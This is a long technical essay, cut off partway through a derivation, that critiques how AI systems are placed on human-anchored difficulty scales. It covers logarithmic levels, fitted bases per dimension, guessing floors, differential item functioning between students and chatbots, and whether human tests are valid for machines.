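Percentages hardly distinguish between very hard items. If one person in 1,000 can solve one item and one in 100,000 can solve another, the success rates are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, although a hundred times as many people can solve the first. An item that 50% of people can solve and one that 60% can solve are ten points apart but about equally hard. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first two items are two levels apart and the second two are less than a tenth of a level apart. A scale for AI has to separate hard items because leading systems now solve many that very few people can.

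Logarithms magnify errors in small success rates. If half the world can solve an item and a language model underestimates that rate by four percentage points, the item's level is only 0.04 too high. If the true rate is 5%, the same error makes the level 0.7 too high. Even on ICAR, where the extrapolation worked best, the average errors were 3 to 4 percentage points. An estimate of 0% has no level, because zero has no logarithm. Replacing it with 0.01% instead of 0.1% raises the item by a whole level.

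### The 95% rule

Zhou and colleagues define an item's level by how many randomly chosen people are needed for at least a 95% chance that one or more of them answers it correctly. Level l corresponds to 10^l people, so level 1 means 10 people, level 3 means 1,000 and level 5 means 100,000.

If p is the world success rate, a random person fails with probability 1 − p, and all n members of a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The rule therefore requires

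1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which is 0.05 or less if pn is at least 3.0. With n = 10^l, the lowest success rate that satisfies the rule is about

p = 3/10^l

At level 3, 0.3% of people can solve the item, so a group of 1,000 would include three solvers on average. An average of one would not be enough, because 37% of such groups would then have no solver at all.

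Romero and colleagues write the relationship as

L = log₁₀(√10/p) = 0.5 − log₁₀ p

The square root of 10 is 3.16, which is close to 3 and gives each group a 95.8% chance of including a solver. For another base, B replaces 10 throughout, and the chance changes to 72% with a base of 1.6 or over 99% with a base of 32.

This formula fails for very easy items. An item that everyone can solve gets level 0.5, so no item can be at level 0. The original rule allows level 0 for items that a group of one person solves at least 95% of the time.

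In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues also mistakenly define an item's level as the highest number that satisfies the 95% rule. An item that satisfies the rule with 1,000 people also satisfies it with 10,000 or a million, so there is no highest number, and the definition should say "lowest". In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they restate the rule without "highest" or "lowest".

### Three meanings of level 3

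The two projects define levels in three ways, and the share of people who can solve a level 3 item differs tenfold between them.

| Convention | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: one person in 10^(l−1) | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 95% rule: L = log₁₀(√10/p) | 32% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Plain logarithm: L = −log₁₀ p | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The rule of thumb came from the knowledge dimensions, whose levels follow the stages of schooling. Zhou and colleagues looked at how many people complete each stage and how specialised the later stages are, and concluded that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They then applied the rule to the other dimensions.

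The rule of thumb and the 95% rule are compatible if levels are whole numbers. If each item is assigned the lowest level that satisfies the 95% rule, level 3 covers items that between 3% and 0.3% of people can solve, and 1% is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The rule of thumb then describes a typical level 3 item, and the 95% rule describes the hardest one. The formula with √10 loses this distinction because it assigns level 3 to the 0.3% item and level 2.5 to the 1% item.

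Romero and colleagues give the formula with √10, but they describe the range from level 2 to level 3 as items that 0.1% to 1% of people can solve, which fits the plain logarithm. They use the plain logarithm, in base B, for their refined scale, then return to √10 when they estimate the bases. Zhou and colleagues also mix conventions. They place a question with ten options at level 1 for guessing, since one guesser in ten gets it right. Their own rule of thumb puts one in ten at level 2, and ten guessers would include at least one correct answer only 65% of the time.

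A level is easy to convert from one convention to another if the original convention is known. If 8% of people could solve the PISA item about walking speed, its level would be 2.1 by the rule of thumb, 1.6 by the formula with √10 and 1.1 by the plain logarithm. But a reader who sees only "level 3" can't tell whether it means one person in 100 or one in 1,000.

Some of the rubrics fit none of these conventions. In Zhou and colleagues' rubric for everyday knowledge, level 2 is what most adults in a society know, such as common traffic signs, but under the rule of thumb only one person in ten should know it. An example at level 3 is knowing that people can pay with cash, credit cards or digital wallets. Far more people know that than the 1% the rule implies, so researchers have to check the levels against human results.

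### Fitting a base to each dimension

Romero and colleagues estimate the base for a dimension, such as knowledge, from the items on which no other demand has a higher rating. They convert each item's estimated world success rate into an observed level, using the formula with √10. They then average the observed levels of all the items with a rating of 1, all those with a rating of 2, and so on up to 5, and fit a straight line through the averages:

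observed level = intercept + m × rated level

If the ratings and the base of 10 were both right, the intercept would be 0 and the slope m would be 1. With a slope of 0.5, the success rate would fall tenfold every two levels, so each level would divide the success rate by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. In general, the base is B = 10^m.

| Dimension | Slope (m) | Intercept | Base (B) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
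| Volume | 1.50 | −0.55 | 31.95 | 0.65 |
| Attention and scan | 1.24 | 0.15 | 17.19 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 0.83 | 0.50 | 6.70 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.71 | 0.80 | 5.08 | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation | 0.50 | 0.27 | 3.17 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality | 0.48 | 2.55 | 2.99 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension and expression | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
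| Spatial reasoning | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.26 | 0.67 |

R² is the share of the variation among the averages that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every average lies on the line. The line for atypicality has an R² of 0.12, so it fits its averages very poorly.

A tenth line, for mind modelling and social cognition, has a negative slope, meaning that items with higher ratings were easier. Romero and colleagues think the reason is probably a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4. The rubric may also be flawed, since the Sally-Anne test has an implausible rating of level 4.

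Romero and colleagues consider metacognition and knowledge well calibrated and see no need to change their bases. But even a base's modest difference from 10 compounds over several levels. From level 1 to level 5, the success rate falls by a factor of 10,000 with a base of 10, but by a factor of only 666 with a base of 5.08.

They explain the steep line for volume by pointing out that long inputs are hard for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. This does not fit the data, because the line compares a language model's ratings with estimates of human success and doesn't use AI systems' own scores. A better explanation would have to cover why people fail long items. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* defines each level of volume above the lowest as taking a competent person about ten times as long as the level below. A base of 32 would mean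 that when an item takes ten times as long, only one thirty-second as many people get it right.

### What the fitted lines imply

The lines give the expected share of people who can solve an item with a given rating. For a knowledge item with a rating of 4, the observed level is 0.80 + 0.71 × 4 = 3.64. The success rate is then 10^(0.5 − 3.64), or about one person in 1,400. For a comprehension item with the same rating, the observed level is 1.02 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.82, which gives a success rate of one person in 21. With the original base of 10, both success rates would be one in 3,200.

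| Dimension | Rated level 1 | Rated level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any dimension, original base of 10 | 32% | 1 in 3,200 |
| Volume | 35% | 1 in 89,000 |
| Attention and scan | 13% | 1 in 41,000 |
| Metacognition | 15% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Knowledge | 10% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Conceptualisation | 54% | 1 in 59 |
| Atypicality | 0.3% | 1 in 9,300 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 19% | 1 in 27 |
| Comprehension and expression | 19% | 1 in 21 |
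| Spatial reasoning | 2.8% | 1 in 71 |

These differences would change how a capability profile looks. An AI system with an ability of 4 in both knowledge and comprehension appears equally good at both, but on the fitted lines, a 4 in knowledge corresponds to items that one person in 1,400 can solve, and a 4 in comprehension to items that one in 21 can.

The success rates in the table are also lower than ordinary averages would be, because Romero and colleagues average levels, not percentages. If half the population can solve one item and 0.5% can solve another, the items' average level is 1.8, which corresponds to a success rate of 5%. The ordinary average would be about 25%.

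Some of the figures are hard to believe. The fitted line gives a success rate of only 2.8% for level 1 spatial reasoning items, yet the rubric's examples of that level include judging whether a flat plate on top of a book is stable. These items should also be among the easiest in the collection, because the filter includes an item in the level 1 average only if it has no rating above 1 on any dimension.

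Changing the base does not correct the intercept. On Romero and colleagues' refined scale, L = −log_B p, a spatial item rated 1 with a success rate of 2.8% would be at level 15.5 when the base is 1.26. A comprehension item rated 4 would be at level 6.6, and a knowledge item with the same rating would be at level 4.4.

Giving every dimension its own base also defeats the purpose of a common scale, because level 4 on the refined scale would mean one person in 666 for knowledge and one in six for comprehension. It would be simpler to keep a base of 10 everywhere and replace each rating with the observed level from the line. A rating of 4 would become 3.6 for knowledge and 1.8 for comprehension, and equal levels would then correspond to equal shares of people. Romero and colleagues similarly propose moving some of the rubrics' levels up or down.

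### How precise the bases are

Each line rests on at most five averages, one for each rated level. With five averages, the standard error of the slope is

m × √((1 − R²)/(3R²))

For knowledge, the standard error of the slope is 0.71 × √(0.23/2.31), or about 0.22. With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, so the slope could be from 0 to 1.42 and the base from 1 to 26. The data are therefore compatible with the original base of 10, and almost compatible with no relationship between the rating and human success.

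The same calculation gives a base between 2 and 140 for attention and between 0.3 and 3,300 for volume, so the evidence that these two bases exceed 10 is weak. The evidence for bases below 10 is stronger. The interval for conceptualisation is 2.3 to 4.3, and the upper ends of the other intervals are 4.2 for quantitative reasoning, 4.2 for comprehension and 1.7 for spatial reasoning. These intervals account only for scatter around the line, not for errors that affect all the averages similarly, such as language models overestimating how many people can solve hard items.

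Several lines are probably based on fewer than five averages. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains that level 5 of the volume rubric is for tasks that would take a competent person at least 16 hours, so level 4 starts at roughly an hour and a half. Hardly any questions in a school test or a short reasoning test take that long. The line for volume therefore most likely depends on levels 1 to 3, and the figure of one person in 89,000 at level 4 is extrapolated from it.

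The few hard items have a large influence on the base. When a line is fitted to five evenly spaced averages, raising the level 5 average by one level raises the slope by 0.2 and multiplies the base by 1.6. If only one knowledge item had a rating of 5, changing its estimated success rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the base for knowledge from 5.1 to 8.1. Giving each average equal weight keeps the many easy items from dominating the line, but it also makes one or two items at level 5 count as much as hundreds at level 1.

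The bases also depend on how the language models adjust the test-takers' results. Suppose 60% of a sample solve one item and 20% solve another, a ratio of three. If a model lowers both rates by the same proportion, the ratio stays at three. If it subtracts 17 percentage points from both, about the average adjustment that three of the models made on ICAR, the rates become 43% and 3% and the ratio rises to about 14. Subtracting makes the line much steeper, although the items and their ratings are the same.

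Other problems make the lines too flat. If a rater sometimes gives an easy item a high rating and a hard item a low one, the averages at different levels move closer together. If the true base were 10 and random error made up a fifth of the variation in the ratings, the slope would fall from 1 to about 0.8 and the base to 6.3. Test designers also tend to leave out questions that almost no candidate can answer, so an item rated 5 in a test for 13-year-olds is probably easier for people than most items with that rating. This lowers the right-hand end of the line.

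### The guessing floor

Guessing limits the observed level of a multiple-choice question, because people can answer correctly without being able to solve it. If everyone guesses at random among four options, 25% succeed, and the observed level is 0.5 − log₁₀ 0.25, or 1.1. However hard the question is, its level can't exceed this unless the wrong options attract more people than chance predicts. Infants and others who can't take the test count as failures, which raises the limit slightly. If they make up a fifth of the population and everyone else guesses, 20% of the whole population succeeds, and the limit is 1.2.

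This limit could make a perfectly calibrated scale look nearly flat. Suppose the true base is 10 and every item has four options.

| Rated level | People who can solve the item | People who answer correctly, including guessers | Observed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 48.7% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3.16% | 27.4% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.316% | 25.2% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.0316% | 25.0% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.00316% | 25.0% | 1.10 |

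A line through these observed levels has a slope of 0.06, which gives a base of 1.15 instead of 10. Romero and colleagues would classify such a dimension as "invariant", as they do comprehension and spatial reasoning, and conclude that its high levels were too easy.

All of the ICAR and UK Biobank items and some of the TIMSS items are multiple-choice, so guessing probably flattens some of the lines. Guessing can't fully explain the lines for comprehension and spatial reasoning, whose observed levels are above 1.1 even at a rating of 1. For success rates to be that low, either many of these items must be open-ended or the language models must have estimated that people would do worse than chance. Fitting separate lines to the open-ended and multiple-choice items would show how much of the flatness comes from guessing.

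Researchers can also correct for guessing directly. With four options, the share of people who can really solve an item is

(p − 0.25)/0.75

If 30% of people answer correctly, about 6.7% can solve the item, and the correction raises its level from 1.0 to 1.7. But this correction requires very accurate success rates. If the estimated rate is 30% but the true rate is 26%, only 1.3% can solve the item, and its level should be 2.4. Even at its best, the extrapolation is typically off by four points, so the correction would not be reliable for hard items.

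### Whether a level can be twice another

Zhou and colleagues say that their scales are ratio scales, on which zero means none of the quantity and one value can be twice another. Length in metres is measured on a ratio scale, but temperature in Celsius isn't, because its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. They want an item at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3, and they interpret this to mean that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Romero and colleagues repeat the claim about halving.

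The levels do not behave this way. The formula with √10 gives a random person log-odds of −0.8 at level 1, −3.4 at level 2 and −8.1 at level 4, so doubling the level from 2 to 4 more than doubles the size of the log-odds. If it halved them instead, the log-odds at level 4 would be −1.7, a success rate of about 15%, and the level 4 item would be easier than the level 2 item, which only 3% can solve.

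Halving the log-odds of success makes an item harder only when the success rate is above 50%, where the log-odds are positive. If a person has a 90% chance of success at one level, doubling the level halves the log-odds and lowers the chance to 75%. Doubling it again lowers the chance to 63%. The chance would never fall below 50%, no matter how many times the level doubled.

The claim also fails for the curves that Zhou and colleagues use to measure AI systems. A system's ability score is the level at which its log-odds of success reach zero, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B in natural science. On a logistic curve, the log-odds fall by the same amount with each level. If they fall by 1 per level, they are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, which correspond to success rates of 91% and 57%. If doubling the level halved the log-odds, the success rate at level 4 would be 76%. If every doubling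 halved them, they would stay above zero at every level, and the system would have no ability score.

The zero point also depends on the convention. An item that everyone can solve is at level 1 by the rule of thumb, 0.5 by the formula with √10 and 0 by the plain logarithm. Two items at levels 6 and 3 by the rule of thumb are at 5.5 and 2.5 by the formula, and at 5 and 2 by the plain logarithm. The first item's level is therefore 2, 2.2 or 2.5 times the second's, depending on the convention, although the share of people who can solve each item does not change.

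With the plain logarithm, doubling the level squares the success rate, so 10% at level 1 becomes 1% at level 2. An item at level 2 is then as hard to solve as two level 1 items together, if success on one is independent of success on the other. Doubling the level is different from "twice" in the ordinary sense. For Volume, each level represents a tenfold increase in time, so an item at level 4 takes about a hundred times as long as one at level 2.

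In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that psychometricians disagree about this. Some defend statements such as "one student's odds are twice another's". Others reply that ability has no natural unit, because stretching the scale unevenly without changing anyone's rank produces a model that fits the data equally well.

Much of the work needs only equal steps between levels, not a true zero. Moving every rating and every ability up by half a level would not change which items an AI system should be able to solve. But the position of zero affects the harmonic mean, the reciprocal-based average that Romero and colleagues use for groups with more than one dimension. The harmonic mean of levels 1 and 4 is 1.6. If a different convention puts both levels half a level lower, the harmonic mean falls by 0.7 to 0.9, while an ordinary average falls by 0.5.

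## Checking that people and AI systems find the same items hard

The levels on a human-anchored scale come from human success rates, and an AI system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Interpreting that ability by human success rates assumes that items that are harder for people are also harder for AI systems. The assumption need not hold for every pair of items, but a system's success rate must fall from each level to the next. Researchers can test this by comparing human and AI success rates item by item, by looking for AI errors on items that nearly everyone solves, and by fitting a statistical model to both groups' answers.

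### Two systems with the same total

Suppose a test has 100 items in five groups of 20, sorted by how many people can solve them.

| Share of people who solve the items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 60% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 25% | 30% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Whole test | 60% | 60% |

Items that are harder for people are also harder for System A. Its success rate drops below half between the items that 50% of people solve and those that 25% solve, and this predicts how it will do on other tests. On a new test with 40 items from the 25% group and ten from the 5% group, it should solve about 12 of the 40 and one of the ten, for a total of 13 out of 50.

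System B has no level, because its success rate never crosses 50%. Something other than human difficulty must determine which items it solves. For example, it might solve every plain-text item and fail every item with a diagram, with plain-text items making up 60% of each group. It could then score anywhere from 0 to 50 on the new 50-item test, depending on how many items have diagrams. Placing B on the human scale because its total matched A's would therefore be misleading.

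The correlation between human success rates and a system's results distinguishes the two, but even a system like A will not reach 1 because each of its answers is either right or wrong. Across the 100 items, its answers have a correlation of only 0.70 with the human rates. Averaging its results within the five groups raises the correlation to 0.98. Studies that pool many models or many attempts will therefore tend to report higher correlations than studies of single answers.

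### Comparing success rates item by item

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports one of the larger comparisons. The researchers gave 21 language models four sets of exam questions with known human difficulties, then used the one-parameter IRT model to estimate how hard each question was for the models. The medical questions came from the US licensing exam, and more than 300 medical students had tried each one.

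| Questions | Number | Correlation between human and AI difficulty | Solved by over 90% of models: all questions | Solved by over 90% of models: hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

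Human difficulty barely predicts the models' results on the medical questions. Of the questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by nearly all the models, compared with 76% of the whole set. On the other three sets, the questions people found hardest were clearly less likely to be easy for the models than the set as a whole. The correlations are still low, partly because so many questions were easy for almost every model that AI difficulty varied little.

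A correlation is also lower when the items span a narrow range of human difficulty. Medical students are a select group, and exam writers leave out questions that all or none of them could answer. If the items on a world scale were three times as spread out in difficulty, the usual correction for range would raise the mathematics correlation from 0.39 to 0.78, but the medical one only from 0.13 to 0.38. These figures are rough because the correction assumes a linear relationship, but they suggest that a shared order of difficulty is more plausible for mathematics than for medical knowledge.

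*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found even less agreement. On most of its data sets, difficulty estimated from AI models had little or no positive correlation with human-based measures, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, some correlations were negative. However, the human-based measures include question length and the number of reasoning steps. A long question can be easy for people, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with observed human success rates.

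Google researchers instead used items whose difficulty they controlled. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) benchmark, with 428 new items in nine subtests modelled on a standard human intelligence test. They made the items progressively harder, for example by lengthening a sequence of digits or adding rules to a visual pattern. AI performance fell significantly on eight of the nine subtests as the items got harder.

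The exception was vocabulary, where the models did about as well on rare English words as on common ones. People usually learn a word by seeing or hearing it repeatedly, so rare words are hard for them. A language model is trained on so much text that even rare words probably appear in it many times. A scale that rated vocabulary items by how often people get them right would therefore distinguish well between people with larger and smaller vocabularies, but it would reveal almost nothing about these models.

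The other eight results support a shared order only indirectly, because the designers set the difficulties and did not measure human success rates. The memory items also go far beyond the human test, which stops at sequences of eight or nine items, while the AIQ sequences have up to 1,600. A model that starts to fail at several hundred digits still follows the human order, because longer sequences are harder for it too, but the length at which it fails has no human percentile.

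### Errors on easy items

A system can, on average, do worse on the items people find harder and still make mistakes that almost no person would. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), some of whom later helped build ADeLe, studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They asked each question in 15 different wordings.

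For each kind of task, they chose a measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert it to the percentage of people expected to fail. These percentages are based on participants' estimates of what people could do, not measured failure rates. Most participants were not experts, so advanced science questions were rated close to 100%.

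All the models' success rates fell as difficulty rose, but there was almost no range of easy items on which a model was reliably correct. The exception was GPT-4 in science, where its scores were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) found a similar pattern in university courses. GPT-4 usually did well where students did well, but it failed some problems on which students earned 50% to 90% of the marks.

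These models are now several generations old, and later evidence is more favourable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* counted the questions that more than half of its 21 models failed. In the third of questions that people found easiest, at most 1.3% met this threshold, and none did on the medical exam. This measure can miss scattered errors. If each model failed a different 5% of the easy questions, the count would be zero.

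ADeLe's single ability score doesn't show how often a system fails easy items. Two systems might both have an ability of 4, yet one might solve 99% of level 1 items and the other 80%. Someone choosing a system for simple but important work would also need to know its success rate at the lower levels.

### Differential item functioning

Comparing raw success rates does not account for differences in overall ability. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a mathematics problem in complicated English may be harder for someone who speaks English as a second language than for a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics. Test designers look for such items to detect unfairness between groups of people, and the same methods can compare people with AI systems.

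One method is to fit a single IRT model to everyone's answers, then let an item have a different difficulty for each group and see whether the fit improves. Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) took the first step in *AUDITA*, using trivia questions about audio clips, such as identifying a song or film theme. They fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 87 people from trivia communities and 18 AI systems. When test-takers had to supply their own answers, people were right 32% of the time and the systems 9%. The average estimated ability was about 0.05 for people and −2.91 for the systems.

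AUDITA reveals little about whether people and AI systems find the same items hard, because Kabir and colleagues gave each item a single difficulty for both groups. Takayama and Shimizu point out that sharing item parameters assumes the items work the same way in both groups. Kabir and colleagues could hardly have tested that assumption with their human data. People gave only 1,517 answers and the collection has 9,690 questions, so at least 84% of the questions have no human answer. The estimated difficulties of those questions come entirely from the AI systems' answers.

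Kabir and colleagues also found that the gap between people and AI widened on harder questions, but this can happen even when item difficulties are the same for both groups. With a discrimination of 1, the model predicts success rates of 95% for people and 52% for AI on an item of difficulty −3. On an item of difficulty −1.4, it predicts 81% and 18%, so the gap grows from 43 to 63 percentage points without any DIF.

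The systems also scored only 15.65% on multiple-choice questions with four options, well below the 25% that guessing would give. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to attractive wrong answers. But when the systems received the question and options without the audio, they scored 1.29%, which is hard to explain unless they usually gave no valid answer. Some of the measured gap in ability may therefore be a difference in how often test-takers guess.

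*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) tested for DIF directly. It used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and a 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, took each test 20 times. The newest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

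For each item, the researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where R is the test-taker's score on all the other items, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ is not zero, a chatbot and a student with equal scores on the rest of the test have different chances on this item. If β₃ is not zero, the size of that difference depends on the score. The researchers flagged an item if either effect was statistically significant and the two group terms together improved the fit by a set amount.

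Ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items were flagged. Students and chatbots had similar average scores in chemistry, at 71% and 76%, but their scores on individual items differed greatly.

| Chemistry item | Students | Chatbots | What the item required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps |
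| 14 | 83% | 46% | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting diagrams of particles in a solution |

Across all 22 chemistry items, the success rates of students and chatbots have a correlation of −0.07, so knowing which items students found hard would not have helped predict which ones the chatbots would fail. With so few items, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.48 to 0.36, which is consistent with a modest positive relationship but not a strong one.

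To see how often the method raised false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method never flagged an entrance-exam item. In chemistry, most false alarms came from three items that barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. One of these was among the ten flagged items, so excluding it leaves nine.

An older method, which compares students and chatbots within bands of similar scores, flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance-exam items. Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that it was too noisy, partly because the two methods often disagreed about which group had the advantage. But in their published lists, the methods disagree about this on all 20 items that both flagged, which is very unlikely to be due to noise. The older method's labels are probably reversed, since they show chatbots having the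 advantage on an item that 66% of students and only 24% of chatbots solved.

The false-alarm test also does not account for a weakness in the chatbot data. The 120 chatbot answer sheets come from only six models, whereas each randomly chosen student is a separate person. A model tends to repeat its mistakes across its twenty runs, so a quirk of one or two models can look like a general difference between people and AI. The largest gaps are too wide to dismiss for this reason, but some of the smaller ones might disappear with more models.

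The reason the items differed is less clear. Two chemistry specialists concluded that chatbots were good at applying formal rules and avoiding common misconceptions, but struggled with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. Long calculations can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots did very well on item 16, which also has several steps. The specialists knew which group each item favoured before they explained the differences, and they did not check the unflagged items for the same features.

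DIF analysis also misses problems that affect all items equally, because it estimates ability from the other items in the same test. For example, the chatbots received each test as a PDF file. If they misread every page to the same degree, the method would treat this as low ability and flag nothing.

Large amounts of DIF can arise even when all the test-takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same questions in English and other languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items showed significant DIF, with an average shift in difficulty of 1.14 on the log-odds scale, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%. Translating a problem seems to change its relative difficulty about as often as replacing students with chatbots does, although the studies used different thresholds,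 so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Some researchers think these mismatches rule out using human tests to measure AI. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Likewise, test designers choose and calibrate items using answers from a particular human population, and have no reason to expect the scores to mean the same thing for a machine.

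Their formal requirement is measurement invariance. If X is a test-taker's answers, ξ the trait that the test measures and g the group, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing whether they are a person or a machine should not change our predictions. DIF in even one item violates this, so the chemistry test fails. So do many tests when designers compare groups of people, and the usual remedy is to link the groups through the items that work alike and estimate the others separately. Whether that is possible for AI depends on how many such items remain.

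Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their empirical example, and the evidence there is strong. According to a summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even with opposite statements. Their answers also didn't form the five groups of traits that human answers do. But a personality questionnaire has no correct answers, and agreeing with everything wouldn't help anyone on a mathematics test, so this example doesn't settle whether ability tests are invalid for AI.

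Memorised items threaten ability tests more directly. Suppose a system could work out the answers to 80% of level 1 items and 20% of level 4 items, but has also memorised 30% of the items at each level from its training data. Its success rates become 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 86% at level 1 and 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 44% at level 4. Memorisation adds 6 points at level 1 and 24 at level 4, so it flattens the curve as well as raising it. The system's ability score, which is the level at which it gets 50% of items right, is then the level at which it can work out only 29% of the answers, because 30% + 0.7 × 29% is about 50%.

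People can memorise answers too, but few have read past exam papers from all over the world. Changing the items slightly can help detect memorisation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites studies in which AI performance collapsed after such changes while people coped much better. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that prior exposure may explain some of the newest chatbots' high scores.

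Machines may also solve an item differently from people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra puzzles about balanced scales in two versions, one in words and one in pictures, with the same equations. Successive models improved much faster on the word version. A test that used only that version would overestimate how well the models could do the same algebra from pictures.

On the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, leading models from 2024 generally scored above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. All but one scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, which relies on pictures, and the exception scored at the 10th. If people's verbal and perceptual scores have a correlation of 0.6, fewer than one in 500,000 people at the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension would be below the 1st in perceptual reasoning. A high verbal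 score is therefore good evidence about a person's other abilities but not about a model's.

Supporters of human-anchored scales can reply that this is a reason to measure each ability separately. If chatbots are good at algebra and bad at diagrams, a test that mixes the two will show a lot of DIF. With a separate scale for each, much of that DIF would show up as a difference between two abilities instead. Zeinfeld and colleagues accept that some of the DIF they found may have this cause. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which used IRT to compare people with question-answering systems, also argued that a single dimension of difficulty was too limiting.

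ADeLe's 18 dimensions apply this idea, but only to text, so none of them covers reading a diagram. Zhou and colleagues also intend the atypicality rating to account for memorisation. If a system solves 90% of typical items at a given level of logical reasoning but only 40% of atypical ones, the lower figure is a better guide to how well it will reason about something new. However, the rater judges how familiar an item is likely to be from its text alone, and cannot check whether a particular system trained on it.

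The strongest evidence for the reply is that ADeLe's ratings predicted AI models' successes on unseen benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues object that human tests lose their predictive value when a machine takes them, and here the ratings kept much of it. But those predictions used only AI results, and GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, estimates human difficulty only moderately well when asked directly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, its estimates correlated with the observed difficulties at 0.40 on average, although it did not have ADeLe's rubrics.

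Romero and colleagues' fitted lines provide some of the missing human evidence, although they rest on language models' estimates of world success rates. The lines are steep for knowledge and attention but nearly flat for comprehension and spatial reasoning, so it is easier to argue that people and AI systems share an order of item difficulty in the first two areas than in the others. Researchers could test this more directly by training the same kind of classifier on individual people's answers, then checking whether it predicts their success on new items as accurately as it predicts AI models' success.

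## Giving an AI system a percentile

If the same items are hard for people and an AI system, researchers can place the system on a human-anchored scale by finding the items it solves half the time. Suppose 10% of people solve each of those items. The system then outperforms 90% of people only if the same 10% solve all of them, and it ranks higher if the successes are spread among more people.

Romero and colleagues offer their levels as an alternative to percentiles, yet they also ask what level of logical reasoning 30% of people can reach. Their pipeline estimates which items 30% of people solve. This doesn't answer the question, because the share of people who solve at least half of such items could be 25% or 15%, depending on how much luck and other influences affect each answer.

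### From a success rate to a percentile

The conversion needs assumptions about how ability varies between people and how reliably it determines success. Ability is usually assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the link between ability and success, the normal ogive model, a close relative of the logistic IRT model, is the easiest to work with. *Individual random effects model for differences in trait distribution among respondents* derives the normal ogive model by supposing that a person solves an item when their ability θ exceeds a threshold, which varies around the item's difficulty b with a standard deviation of σ. This variation covers everything other than general ability that affects success, such as familiarity with the topic or a careless slip.

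The percentile then follows in four steps:

1. The difference between a random person's ability and the threshold is normally distributed, with an average of −b and a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²).
2. The person succeeds when this difference is above zero, so the item's success rate is p = Φ(−b/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.
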